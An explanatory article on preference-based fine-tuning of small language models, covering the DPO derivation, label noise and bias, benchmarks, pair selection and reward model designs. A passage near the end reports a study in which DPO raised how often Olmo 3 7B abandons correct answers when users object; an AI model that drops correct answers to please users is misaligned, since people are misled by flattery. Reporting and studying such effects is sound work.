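# Reward sources for preference-based fine-tuning of small language models

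## How does a preference label change a language model?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens, which gives it broad knowledge but doesn't train it to answer requests. In supervised fine-tuning, they then collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make those answers more probable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that this stage reinforces every token of every example equally. The examples give the model answers to imitate but don't rank one acceptable answer above another.

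Preference-based fine-tuning adds a ranking of answers to the training data. Each example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The model being trained is called the policy. The training procedure measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy, normally taken right after supervised fine-tuning.

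The reward source is whatever decides which of two answers is better. It may be a reward model, which is trained on earlier preference data to give any answer a numerical score. It may also be an AI judge, which is a general language model prompted to score or compare answers, or a rubric judge, which is an AI judge that grades against explicit written criteria. An ensemble combines the judgments of several reward models or judges into one label. People can also read both answers and pick the better one. The form of the label and the training step that follows are the same in all five cases, so changing the source affects the policy only by changing which answer is labeled better in each pair.

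Developers of small language models (here, models of up to about 10 billion parameters) often train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), mainly because it needs less memory and computation than the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older method, developers first fit a reward model to the pairs. They then have the policy write new answers, score them with the reward model, and update the policy towards higher scores, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). According to Wang and colleagues, PPO holds four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value model, which estimates the reward still to come as the policy writes an answer. The policy also has to generate new text at every update. DPO needs only the policy and the reference, and because the reference never changes, a developer can compute its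 probabilities once, store them and unload the model.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods by training a 13-billion-parameter model with each on the same five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across the tests, with its largest lead in coding (2.9 points) and a deficit in truthfulness (2.5 points). The choice of data mattered far more, with average scores after DPO ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets. The model started at 56.8, so some of the data made it worse. Those datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels, so the spread does not measure the effect of the reward source alone. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics or code, reinforcement learning on that check gives a stronger signal than any preference label. DPO is better suited to open-ended requests with no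 answer key.

### From a preference to a loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives its method from the reinforcement learning objective but removes the need for the two compute-intensive parts of reinforcement learning, the separate reward model and the sampling loop. The derivation takes four steps.

It begins with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Suppose that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y). The probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is then

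P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 2.20 gives 0.9. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. The derivation uses this fact at the end.

The second ingredient is the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The policy π should earn a high reward without drifting far from the reference π₀:

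maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has drifted from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over answers that the policy writes, and it is zero when the two models agree completely. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty on this drift. The penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is still accurate and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

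For any given reward this objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The best policy, π*, multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by the partition function Z(x), which is the sum of all these products, makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because the objective for a single prompt can be rewritten as −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy π, and the first reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*. The formula is of little direct use because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could write, which is infeasible to compute.

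The last step turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The troublesome Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, and so the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel. What remains is a preference probability in terms of quantities that a developer can compute. Writing y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, and fitting the policy to the labels by maximum likelihood, one obtains the DPO loss for a pair:

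L = −log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ).

The quantity β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) is the implicit reward of an answer. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable. DPO therefore fits a reward model, which is the same network as the policy.

### One pair worked through

Suppose β = 0.1 and both answers in a pair have a log-probability of −41 under the reference model. Log-probabilities of whole answers are large negative numbers because they add up over tokens. After some training, the policy gives −40 to the chosen answer and −42 to the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × (−40 + 41) = 0.1 and 0.1 × (−42 + 41) = −0.1, so the scaled gap between them is 0.2. The loss is −log σ(0.2), or about 0.598.

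This pair's effect on the policy depends on the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change. Rafailov and colleagues show that a training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to β times a weight. The weight is σ(implicit reward of the rejected answer − implicit reward of the chosen answer), which in the example is σ(−0.2), or about 0.45. In their experiments, the model could degenerate without this weight.

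If the reward source had mistakenly labelled the same two answers the other way round, the gap would be −0.2, the loss about 0.798 and the weight about 0.55.

| State of the pair | Scaled gap | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, either label | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Example pair, correct label | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| Example pair, flipped label | −0.2 | 0.798 | 0.55 |
| Later in training, correct label | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
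| Later in training, flipped label | −2 | 2.127 | 0.88 |

When the model already favors the better response, a wrong label has a larger effect on it than a correct one. The wrong label's weight is larger by a factor of e raised to the size of the gap. That factor is 1.2 in the example and 7.4 when the gap reaches 2. As the model learns from the correct labels, the gap grows, so those labels have less effect and the wrong ones have more. In a long training run on noisy pairs, much of the gradient can therefore come from the wrong labels.

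The DPO loss constrains how probable the two answers are relative to each other but not their absolute probabilities. If the policy gave them log-probabilities of −50 and −52 instead of −40 and −42, the gap would still be 0.2 and the loss would still be 0.598, although both answers would be far less probable than under the reference.

The DPO loss uses only which answer the reward source preferred, not the scores it gave. If a judge gives two answers 9 and 8 out of 10, or 9 and 2, the label is the same, and so are the loss and gradient for the same log-probabilities. A reward model with scores between −30 and 30 and a judge with a ten-point scale are therefore interchangeable if they rank the answers in the same order. The score gap, or margin, can still influence training if a developer uses it to select which answers to pair before the loss is computed. Otherwise, strength of preference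 affects the policy only through how consistent the labels are across many similar pairs. A strong preference produces nearly unanimous labels, while a weak one produces divided labels. A source that always ranks one kind of answer first by a small margin has the same effect on DPO training as one that always does so by a large margin.

### Random error and bias

The share of labels favouring an answer indicates how strongly it is preferred, so the pattern of a source's errors matters as much as their number. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses the simplest pattern, in which each label flips with the same probability ε whatever the answers contain. If labellers truly prefer A with probability p, the share of labels favouring A becomes (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, that is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this drop from 0.9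 to 0.74 reduces the implied reward gap from 2.20 to 1.05.

The gap has roughly halved, but its sign stays the same for any flip rate below one half, so the policy still learns the right ordering. The gap shrinks most for strong preferences. With 20% random flips, the observed share can never exceed 0.8, so no gap can exceed 1.39, even for a pair on which every labeller would agree.

More data can make up for the loss of signal. Chowdhury and colleagues propose a corrected loss, robust DPO, which assumes that the flip rate is known:

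L(robust) = [(1 − ε) · L(as labelled) − ε · L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random label flips, the robust DPO loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels. In theory, under simplifying assumptions about the policy, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to reach the same quality as with clean labels, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 2.8 times at 20% and 6.3 times at 30%. In one test, GPT-2 large, which has under a billion parameters, was trained to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, plain DPO reached a mean sentiment score of 0.88, compared with 0.99 on clean labels, and robust DPO reached 0.99 despite the flips.

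Random label errors do more harm in general instruction following than in film-review sentiment, which is an easy target. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers from many models, scored by GPT-4. They flipped a fixed share of the labels at random and compared the result with the same training on unflipped labels, using a separate reward model to judge which answer was better. A score of 50% would mean no loss. Plain DPO scored 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. Robust DPO, given the true flip rate, recovered part of the loss, scoring 49.4%, 46.6% and 40.0%. So even when the labels still favour the better answer on average, random errors do harm in a real run, where the policy sees each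 pair only once or twice and fits its label individually.

Luo and colleagues got better results with a method that estimates a reliability weight for each pair and discounts labels that the trained policy strongly contradicts. It scored between 53% and 55% at every flip rate. With no labels flipped, it scored 52.8%, which suggests that the original UltraFeedback labels contain errors worth discounting.

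In *PLC-DPO* (2026), an independent reward model disagreed with UltraFeedback's label on 22.9% of 8,000 held-out pairs. Both the reward model and the labels can be wrong, so this is not an error rate for either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. Real errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across pairs. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) treats it as more realistic that labels flip more often when the two answers are close in quality. Such errors should do less damage than the uniform flips in these experiments, since it matters little which of two nearly equal answers the policy favours.

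More labels from the same judge do not correct its bias, because the DPO loss cannot distinguish bias from a genuine preference. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time. DPO will fit a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of the longer answer, and ten times as many labels from that judge will only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise. Bias can also reverse a preference. Suppose a short answer is better by a reward gap of 0.5, so that unbiased labellers would choose it 62% of the time. If the judge's bias adds 0.85 to the longer answer's reward, the short answer wins only 41% of the labels, and the policy learns to prefer the worse answer.

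Luo and colleagues separated the two effects in a simulation. They generated pairs from a known linear preference and measured the angle between its direction and the one DPO recovered. The angle was about 0.15 radians with correct labels, 0.38 with randomly flipped labels, and 0.59 when the flips were tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference. The robust loss, which corrects for the overall flip rate, reduced the total error for both kinds of flip but did not change either angle. Knowing how often a source errs helps restore the strength of the learned preference, but it doesn't show how the errors changed its direction.

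Length is the best-documented bias. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on human preferences between dialogue answers. The chosen answers were only 5% longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7. After DPO, the model's own answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths typical of the training data. When Park and colleagues added a term to the loss to offset the difference in length, the answers stayed much closer to their original length.

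The reward source is only one cause of this growth. The DPO loss sums log-probabilities over tokens, so longer answers contribute more terms, and *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) traces part of the verbosity to this imbalance. Comparing equal numbers of tokens from the two answers reduced the verbosity. Once a policy favors long answers, its implicit reward does too. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used a trained model's implicit reward to label new pairs, and the winning answers averaged 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones before it added a length penalty. Repeated rounds of training can feed such a bias back into the policy.

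### What the benchmarks measure

Comparisons of reward sources use a few measures, most of which rely on an AI judge. The basic measure is the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to that of a fixed baseline. It means little unless we know the baseline and the judge. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge summaries and checked its judgments against people's. On the closest comparison, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 67% to 70% of the time, depending on its prompt, and two human raters agreed with each other 65% of the time. An AI judge can thus replace a human rater on such a task, but its preferences may overlap with those of an AI reward source, and a policy trained on one judge's preferences has an advantage when a similar judge evaluates it.

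AlpacaEval 2.0 measures a model's win rate on 805 fixed instructions against answers from GPT-4 Turbo, which also acts as judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length distorts this score. Against its own standard answers, the baseline model scored 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. To correct for this, the paper fits a logistic regression that explains the judge's preferences by which model wrote the answer, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. The length-controlled win rate is what the regression predicts when the length difference is set to zero. With this correction, the same two requests moved the score only between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

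Length-controlled win rates correct only partly for length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the length requested in the prompt changed. A difference of two or three points between reward sources on this measure may therefore be partly due to length.

To build Arena-Hard, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts down to 500 harder ones that demand specific knowledge or problem solving. A judge compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4 on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour an answer because of its position. A Bradley-Terry fit converts the 1,000 verdicts into a score. The harder prompts help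 to tell similar models apart. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of model pairs with confidence, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench, an older and smaller judge-based test.

IFEval uses a program instead of a judge to check whether a model follows the instructions in its prompts, such as a minimum number of words or a required format. The score is the share of instructions the model follows, so a judge's preference for length or style can't affect it, but it doesn't measure whether the answer is good.

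RewardBench tests the reward source rather than the policy. Each prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer, and the prompts fall into four groups (chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning). The score is the share of pairs that a reward model or judge orders correctly, so guessing gives 50%. For its successor, *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected new human prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes the set as having 1,865 cases in six subsets. In five of them, the source must find the one chosen answer among four, so guessing gives 25%.

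A higher score on such a test does not guarantee a better policy. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate highly with results after training, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation for the original RewardBench among the top reward models. In *AIR* (2025), He, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO, labelling answers once with a reward model that scored 94.3 on RewardBench and once with a prompted AI judge that scored 84.0. The policy trained on the judge's labels scored 1.4 points higher on average.

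## How are scored answers turned into training pairs?

Most recipes follow the same steps as UltraFeedback. The developer collects prompts, has several models answer each one, and scores every answer with the reward source. The developer then pairs a high-scoring answer, labeled "chosen", with a lower-scoring answer to the same prompt, labeled "rejected", and discards pairs that would teach the policy little.

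Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for turning Meta's Llama 3 base models into assistants, applied these steps to 271,000 prompts. Large models such as Llama 3.1 70B wrote the answers, and GPT-4o scored them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the scoring alone cost about $10,000.

The developer can sample answers from the policy itself (on-policy) or use answers written by other models or people (off-policy). On-policy sampling usually needs a high temperature setting, which makes the choice of each token more random, because otherwise the samples would be nearly identical. On-policy answers contain the mistakes that the policy actually makes, while off-policy answers can contain things it would rarely write.

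The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of answers. Four answers give 6 pairs and eight give 28, so a developer with eight scored answers can choose which pairs to train on. Many of these pairs are of little use. When He and colleagues had a judge score answers from 0 to 9, the most common gaps between two answers' scores were zero and one, and a gap of zero gives no preference label.

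### One prompt under three rules

Suppose a judge uses the same ten-point scale to score four answers to one prompt, and gives A a 9, B a 7, C a 6 and D a 3. The table shows which of the six possible pairs remain under each of three common rules.

| Chosen over rejected | Gap | Best against worst | Moderate gap (2 or 3) | Largest gaps (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | | kept | |
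| A over C | 3 | | kept | |
| A over D | 6 | kept | | kept |
| B over C | 1 | | | |
| B over D | 4 | | | kept |
| C over D | 3 | | kept | |

Pairing the best answer with the worst gives one pair per prompt, and its label is very probably right. But D may be so poor that the policy would almost never write it, and making it even less probable would then achieve little. Keeping only the pairs with the largest score gaps adds a second pair with D as the rejected answer, so the policy still gets no information about what makes A better than B. Across a dataset, this rule also favours prompts on which some model failed badly.

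The moderate rule keeps three pairs, with C as the rejected answer in one and the chosen answer in another. Also requiring the chosen answer to score at least 8 removes C over D. None of the rules keeps B over C, because a one-point gap may be only noise in the judge's scores.

### Which prompts and pairs helped in a controlled test

In the AIR study (short for annotations, instructions and response pairs), He and colleagues tested such rules one at a time. They started from Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning and drew on a pool of 17 open models. For each prompt they took four on-policy and four off-policy answers, which Llama 3.1 70B scored from 0 to 9. Each experiment used 30,000 pairs and one pass of plain DPO. The results are averages over benchmarks of chat, reasoning, mathematics and code.

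To select prompts, they scored five answers from different models and computed the variance of the scores. Prompts with a variance of at most 1.5 worked best, beating those with higher variance by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. Low-variance prompts also beat prompts that two large models had rated as top quality, by 2.2 points on average. The example prompt above has a variance of 4.7, which is over the limit. A prompt whose answers score 9, 8, 7 and 7 has a variance of 0.7 and still yields two pairs whose scores differ by 2.

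He et al. think low-variance prompts help because the policy has to learn fine distinctions between answers instead of how to avoid obvious errors. But part of the gain may come from better answers. Most models in the pool averaged close to 7, so a prompt with widely spread scores must have received some poor answers.

Training worked best on pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 points. By comparison, a gap of 1 lowered results by 1.29 points on average, and a gap of 4 or more lowered them by 5.42 points. On Arena-Hard, the drops were 0.2 and 11.8 points. The judge's labels are least reliable for pairs with small gaps, yet those pairs hurt the policy much less than pairs with large gaps did. This fits the earlier point that mistakes in ranking nearly equal answers do little damage.

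The absolute score of the chosen answer had the largest effect. With the distribution of gaps held constant, pairs whose chosen answer scored 8 or 9 beat pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less by 9.35 points on average and by 17.1 on Arena-Hard. In their summary, He and colleagues say the threshold of 8 ensures that both answers are good, but in the experiment they applied it only to the chosen answer. They could hardly have applied it to both, because two answers that score at least 8 on a scale ending at 9 can't differ by 2. With a gap of 2 or 3, the rejected answers score between 5 and 7, which means they are decent but have some faults.

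Pairing one on-policy answer with one off-policy answer also helped, beating purely off-policy pairs by 1.38 points and purely on-policy pairs by 2.56. The benefit depended on allowing either kind to be the chosen answer. When every chosen answer was on-policy and every rejected one off-policy, the average over three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 23.4. With the roles reversed, it fell to 15.9, below the model's score of 16.9 before preference training. In both cases, the policy could fit the labels by telling the two kinds of answer apart, without learning what made an answer better.

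Finally, He and colleagues added the rules one after another to an ordinary dataset, this time with 14,000 pairs at every step.

| Rule | Tested separately (30,000 pairs) | Added in sequence (14,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of 2 or 3 | +1.29 over a gap of 1, +5.42 over 4 or more | +0.45 |
| Chosen answer scores at least 8 | +9.35 over 6 or less | +1.36 |
| One on-policy and one off-policy answer | +1.38 over off-policy only, +2.56 over on-policy only | +0.65 |
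| Low-variance prompts | +2.2 over prompts rated top quality | +1.07 |

The gains in the last column are more useful to a developer than the separate tests, which often compare a good rule with a deliberately bad one. Few datasets consist entirely of pairs with poor chosen answers. Ordinary preference pairs raised the model's average from 34.0 to 40.4. A simpler judge prompt raised it to 42.2, and the four selection rules together added another 3.5 points. The same rules also did better than the alternatives when Qwen2.5 72B replaced Llama as the judge, but all these experiments fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model.

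### Selecting pairs before paying for labels

AIR's filters don't reduce the amount of labelling, because they need the scores first. Active selection tries to reduce it by predicting which pairs are worth labelling. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in online DPO, where the current policy writes new answers throughout training and a reward source labels them.

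The active method first picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, measured by how low a probability it assigns to its own sampled answers on average. From those prompts, the method then takes the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, the quantity that DPO fits. The baseline draws pairs at random from the same kind of pool and gets the same number of labels.

Oh and colleagues ran the comparison on four models of between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, with 10,000 examples each for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. The labels came from three reward models, DeBERTa-v3-large (deliberately weak), Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (strong) and Beaver-7B (specialised in safety), and from three sizes of GPT-5 used as AI judges. Oh and colleagues measured each trained policy's win rate against its starting point, and its change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks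 to check for damage to its general abilities.

Active selection brought no consistent gain in win rate over random selection. With Qwen3 1.7B and the Skywork reward model, both methods won roughly 50% to 60% of comparisons, with no significant difference. Random selection also remained competitive when GPT-5 provided better labels for Qwen2.5 7B. Active selection added a time overhead of about 20 times per cycle of labelling and updating. Random selection probably does well because answers from the current policy are already relevant to it, so a random sample covers most of what there is to learn.

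The one clear benefit of active selection was stability. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness on DeBERTa's labels, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points with random selection and only 0.4 with active selection. The random-selection results varied widely (a standard deviation of 14 points) because some runs collapsed and others didn't. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

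These results do not contradict AIR's, because Oh and colleagues tested only one method of active selection, which relied on the policy's own probabilities, whereas AIR filtered by the scores of a much larger judge. The active method favours large gaps in implicit reward, and large gaps in the judge's scores were the least useful kind in AIR. A developer who already has scores can filter by them with almost no extra work, while one who is still deciding what to label can reasonably pick at random.

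### Pairs labelled by model strength

Pairs can also be labeled without scoring any answers. A stronger model and a weaker model both answer each prompt, and the stronger model's answer is always the chosen one. Geng and colleagues call this delta learning, after the difference in quality between the two answers. They argue that this difference is enough to improve a policy even when both answers are worse than what the policy could write itself.

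A small experiment shows why this can work. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, closer to the examples. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two raised it to 81.1, far beyond either example, because DPO had trained the model to favour more headings. With the labels reversed, the average was 1.1, and with three headings in both answers, it was almost unchanged at 6.1.

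Geng and colleagues also give a proof for a simpler model, logistic regression. Each training step moves the student's parameters along the difference between the two teachers' parameters, towards the stronger teacher's and away from the weaker teacher's. Because the stronger teacher is closer to the truth, this difference points partly in the right direction, however weak both teachers are. The teachers' errors also contribute to the step, but with many parameters those errors are mostly unrelated to the student's and rarely reinforce them. For example, if the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 parameters.

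A realistic test kept Tülu 3's prompts and its fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model but replaced the preference data. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. Training on these pairs raised the model's average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data, which used GPT-4o's scores. Generating the answers took about 6% of the computation used for the original data. Training OLMo 2 7B on answers from the same two Qwen models gave about the same result as training it on judge-labelled data (55.0 against 54.8).

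A larger difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers helps up to a point. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from all pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average difference in rating grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Chosen answers from a model much weaker than the policy helped less, and those from models stronger than the policy added little. The two datasets with chosen answers from the 72B model and rejected answers from the 32B or 14B model made the policy worse. The probabilities of both answers fell during training on these datasets, which the DPO loss allows. This may be especially harmful when even the rejected answers are better than the policy's own.

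Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. The developers trained it with a variant of DPO on two sets of pairs. For direct answers, they used Tülu 3's judge-labelled pairs. For reasoning, they took Qwen3 32B's answers as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected. They reported gains in mathematics, coding and chat but did not compare the two kinds of label.

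*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses the same two Qwen3 models for its reasoning version, with 200,000 prompts. The developers did not use a judge because a judge needs varied answers to choose between, and few open reasoning models existed to write them. Further supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's answers made the model worse, but using the same answers as the chosen half of DPO pairs improved it on most tests. The 7B version rose from 57.6 to 62.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 67.8 to 75.1 on a coding test, but lost two points on IFEval. For the version that answers directly, the developers combined both kinds of pair and found that each brought improvements that the other did not.

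### How much does the label itself contribute?

Most of these comparisons change both the answers and the labels, but one experiment by Geng and colleagues changes only the labels. They had GPT-4o choose the better answer in each pair written by Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. GPT-4o agreed with the rule based on model size on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, against 63.4 for the size rule, so relabelling almost a fifth of the pairs lowered the average by half a point. Either set of labels improved the model by about six points.

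Some individual tests showed larger differences than the average. GPT-4o's labels led by 4.7 points on a test of truthfulness but trailed by 2.0 in mathematics, and the two sets also diverged on AlpacaEval 2.0. Overall, the labels still have to favor the better answers. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 63.9 to 64.3 when trained to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's, and fell to 63.2 when Geng and colleagues reversed the labels.

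More recent work is less favourable to labels based on model strength alone. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) took the prompts from a judge-labelled dataset and built five new datasets, each with answers from a single pair of models. On OLMo 2 1B, the original data raised the average score by 4.8 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 on average. Six other models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters also did better with the judge-labelled data. The five pairs included the Qwen3 32B and 0.6B combination used for Olmo 3, but not the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best for Geng and colleagues.

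Curci and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the same shortcut that appeared in AIR, where the policy could tell the chosen answer by its author. Suppose the stronger model uses some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, in a share p of its answers and the weaker model in a share q. If the models write independently, someone who looks only at that feature can pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

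1/2 + |p − q| / 2.

If one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, a feature found in 80% of the first model's answers and 30% of the second's is enough to pick the chosen answer 75% of the time, guessing when both or neither have it. More data from the same two models won't reduce that figure. Length was such a feature in several of the datasets. Qwen3 4B's answers were longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the chosen answer was longer in only 55% of the judge-labelled pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs showed no such difference in length, but formatting could still reveal which model wrote each answer. When a judge compares answers from many models, the same model's answers are chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, so its habits predict the label less well, though the judge's own biases remain.

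An unwanted trait can pass to the policy in this way even if no single example displays it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, although the training data contained no clear examples of this. The main data combined 125,000 pairs labelled by model strength with 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Training on only the pairs labelled by model strength gave a rate of 35%, and reversing their labels gave 0.6%. Training on only the GPT-4.1 pairs produced less than half of the full increase. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers in the pairs labelled by model strength, abandons correct answers after an objection 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B.

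To test how much variety alone would help, Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models and labelled them by the models' benchmark results, again without a judge. Three of the four policies improved on the single-pair average, with Gemma 2 2B gaining 2.0 points instead of 0.8. All four still did much worse than with the judge-labelled data, although roughly the same models had produced the original dataset's answers. This suggests that the judge's decisions on individual answers help, but the two datasets also pair answers differently, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels.

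Much of the benefit of preference data therefore comes from the choice of answers to compare. If two models differ clearly in ability, preferring the stronger model's answer can replace a judge's label with little loss in average score, but the policy may also learn the stronger model's habits. A judge's labels help more when the answers are close in quality or come from a varied pool. When both answers are sampled from the same policy, the ranking has to come entirely from the reward source.

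## What does a trained reward model contribute?

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model that can already follow instructions and replace its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with a layer that produces a single score. The network reads the prompt and the whole answer, and the new layer turns its internal state at the final token into the score. Developers then train it on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss:

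L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

This is the DPO loss with the network's score r in place of the implicit reward. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so training doesn't ensure that scores are comparable between prompts. A reward model may give an 8 to a very good answer to one prompt and to a poor answer to another, so a developer can't simply reuse AIR's rule that the chosen answer must score at least 8.

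Reward models also score on different scales. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models, reports typical gaps between chosen and rejected answers of 4 to 10 units for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. Anyone who wants to keep only moderate gaps therefore has to define "moderate" separately for each model, for example from the distribution of its gaps.

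Labelling with a reward model takes little compute because the model generates no text. Scoring eight answers takes eight forward passes, and the scores rank all 28 possible pairs. The main expense is the training data, which consists of preference judgments made by people or larger models. The trained reward model applies those judgments to new answers at a small fraction of the original cost.

A reward model's quality depends on its starting model as well as its training data. Among the reward models Malik and colleagues trained, those built on Qwen 2.5 7B judged mathematics better than 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama. Data collected for the Skywork reward models helped most with safety and with spotting off-topic answers, while Tülu 3's preference data helped with factual accuracy. For every starting model, training on both datasets worked better than training on either alone.

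### Three designs

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) presents ArmoRM, a reward model designed to keep information that preference pairs discard, such as UltraFeedback's separate ratings of each answer for several qualities. ArmoRM adds a layer to a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model. The layer predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code readability, and was trained on about 585,000 rated examples from eight datasets.

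A second, small network reads the prompt and gives each of the 19 ratings a weight, with the weights adding up to one. Suppose there were only two ratings, and answer A scored 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while answer B scored 0.5 and 0.9. For a mathematics question, the weights might be 0.9 and 0.1, and A would win by 0.74 to 0.54. For a request about poisons, they might be 0.2 and 0.8, and B would win by 0.82 to 0.32. The network learned to assign the weights from about a million preference pairs.

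ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the reward model it was built on scored 83.6. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a prompted judge, scored 84.2, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM's main network stayed frozen, so training the added parts took only a CPU and one GPU.

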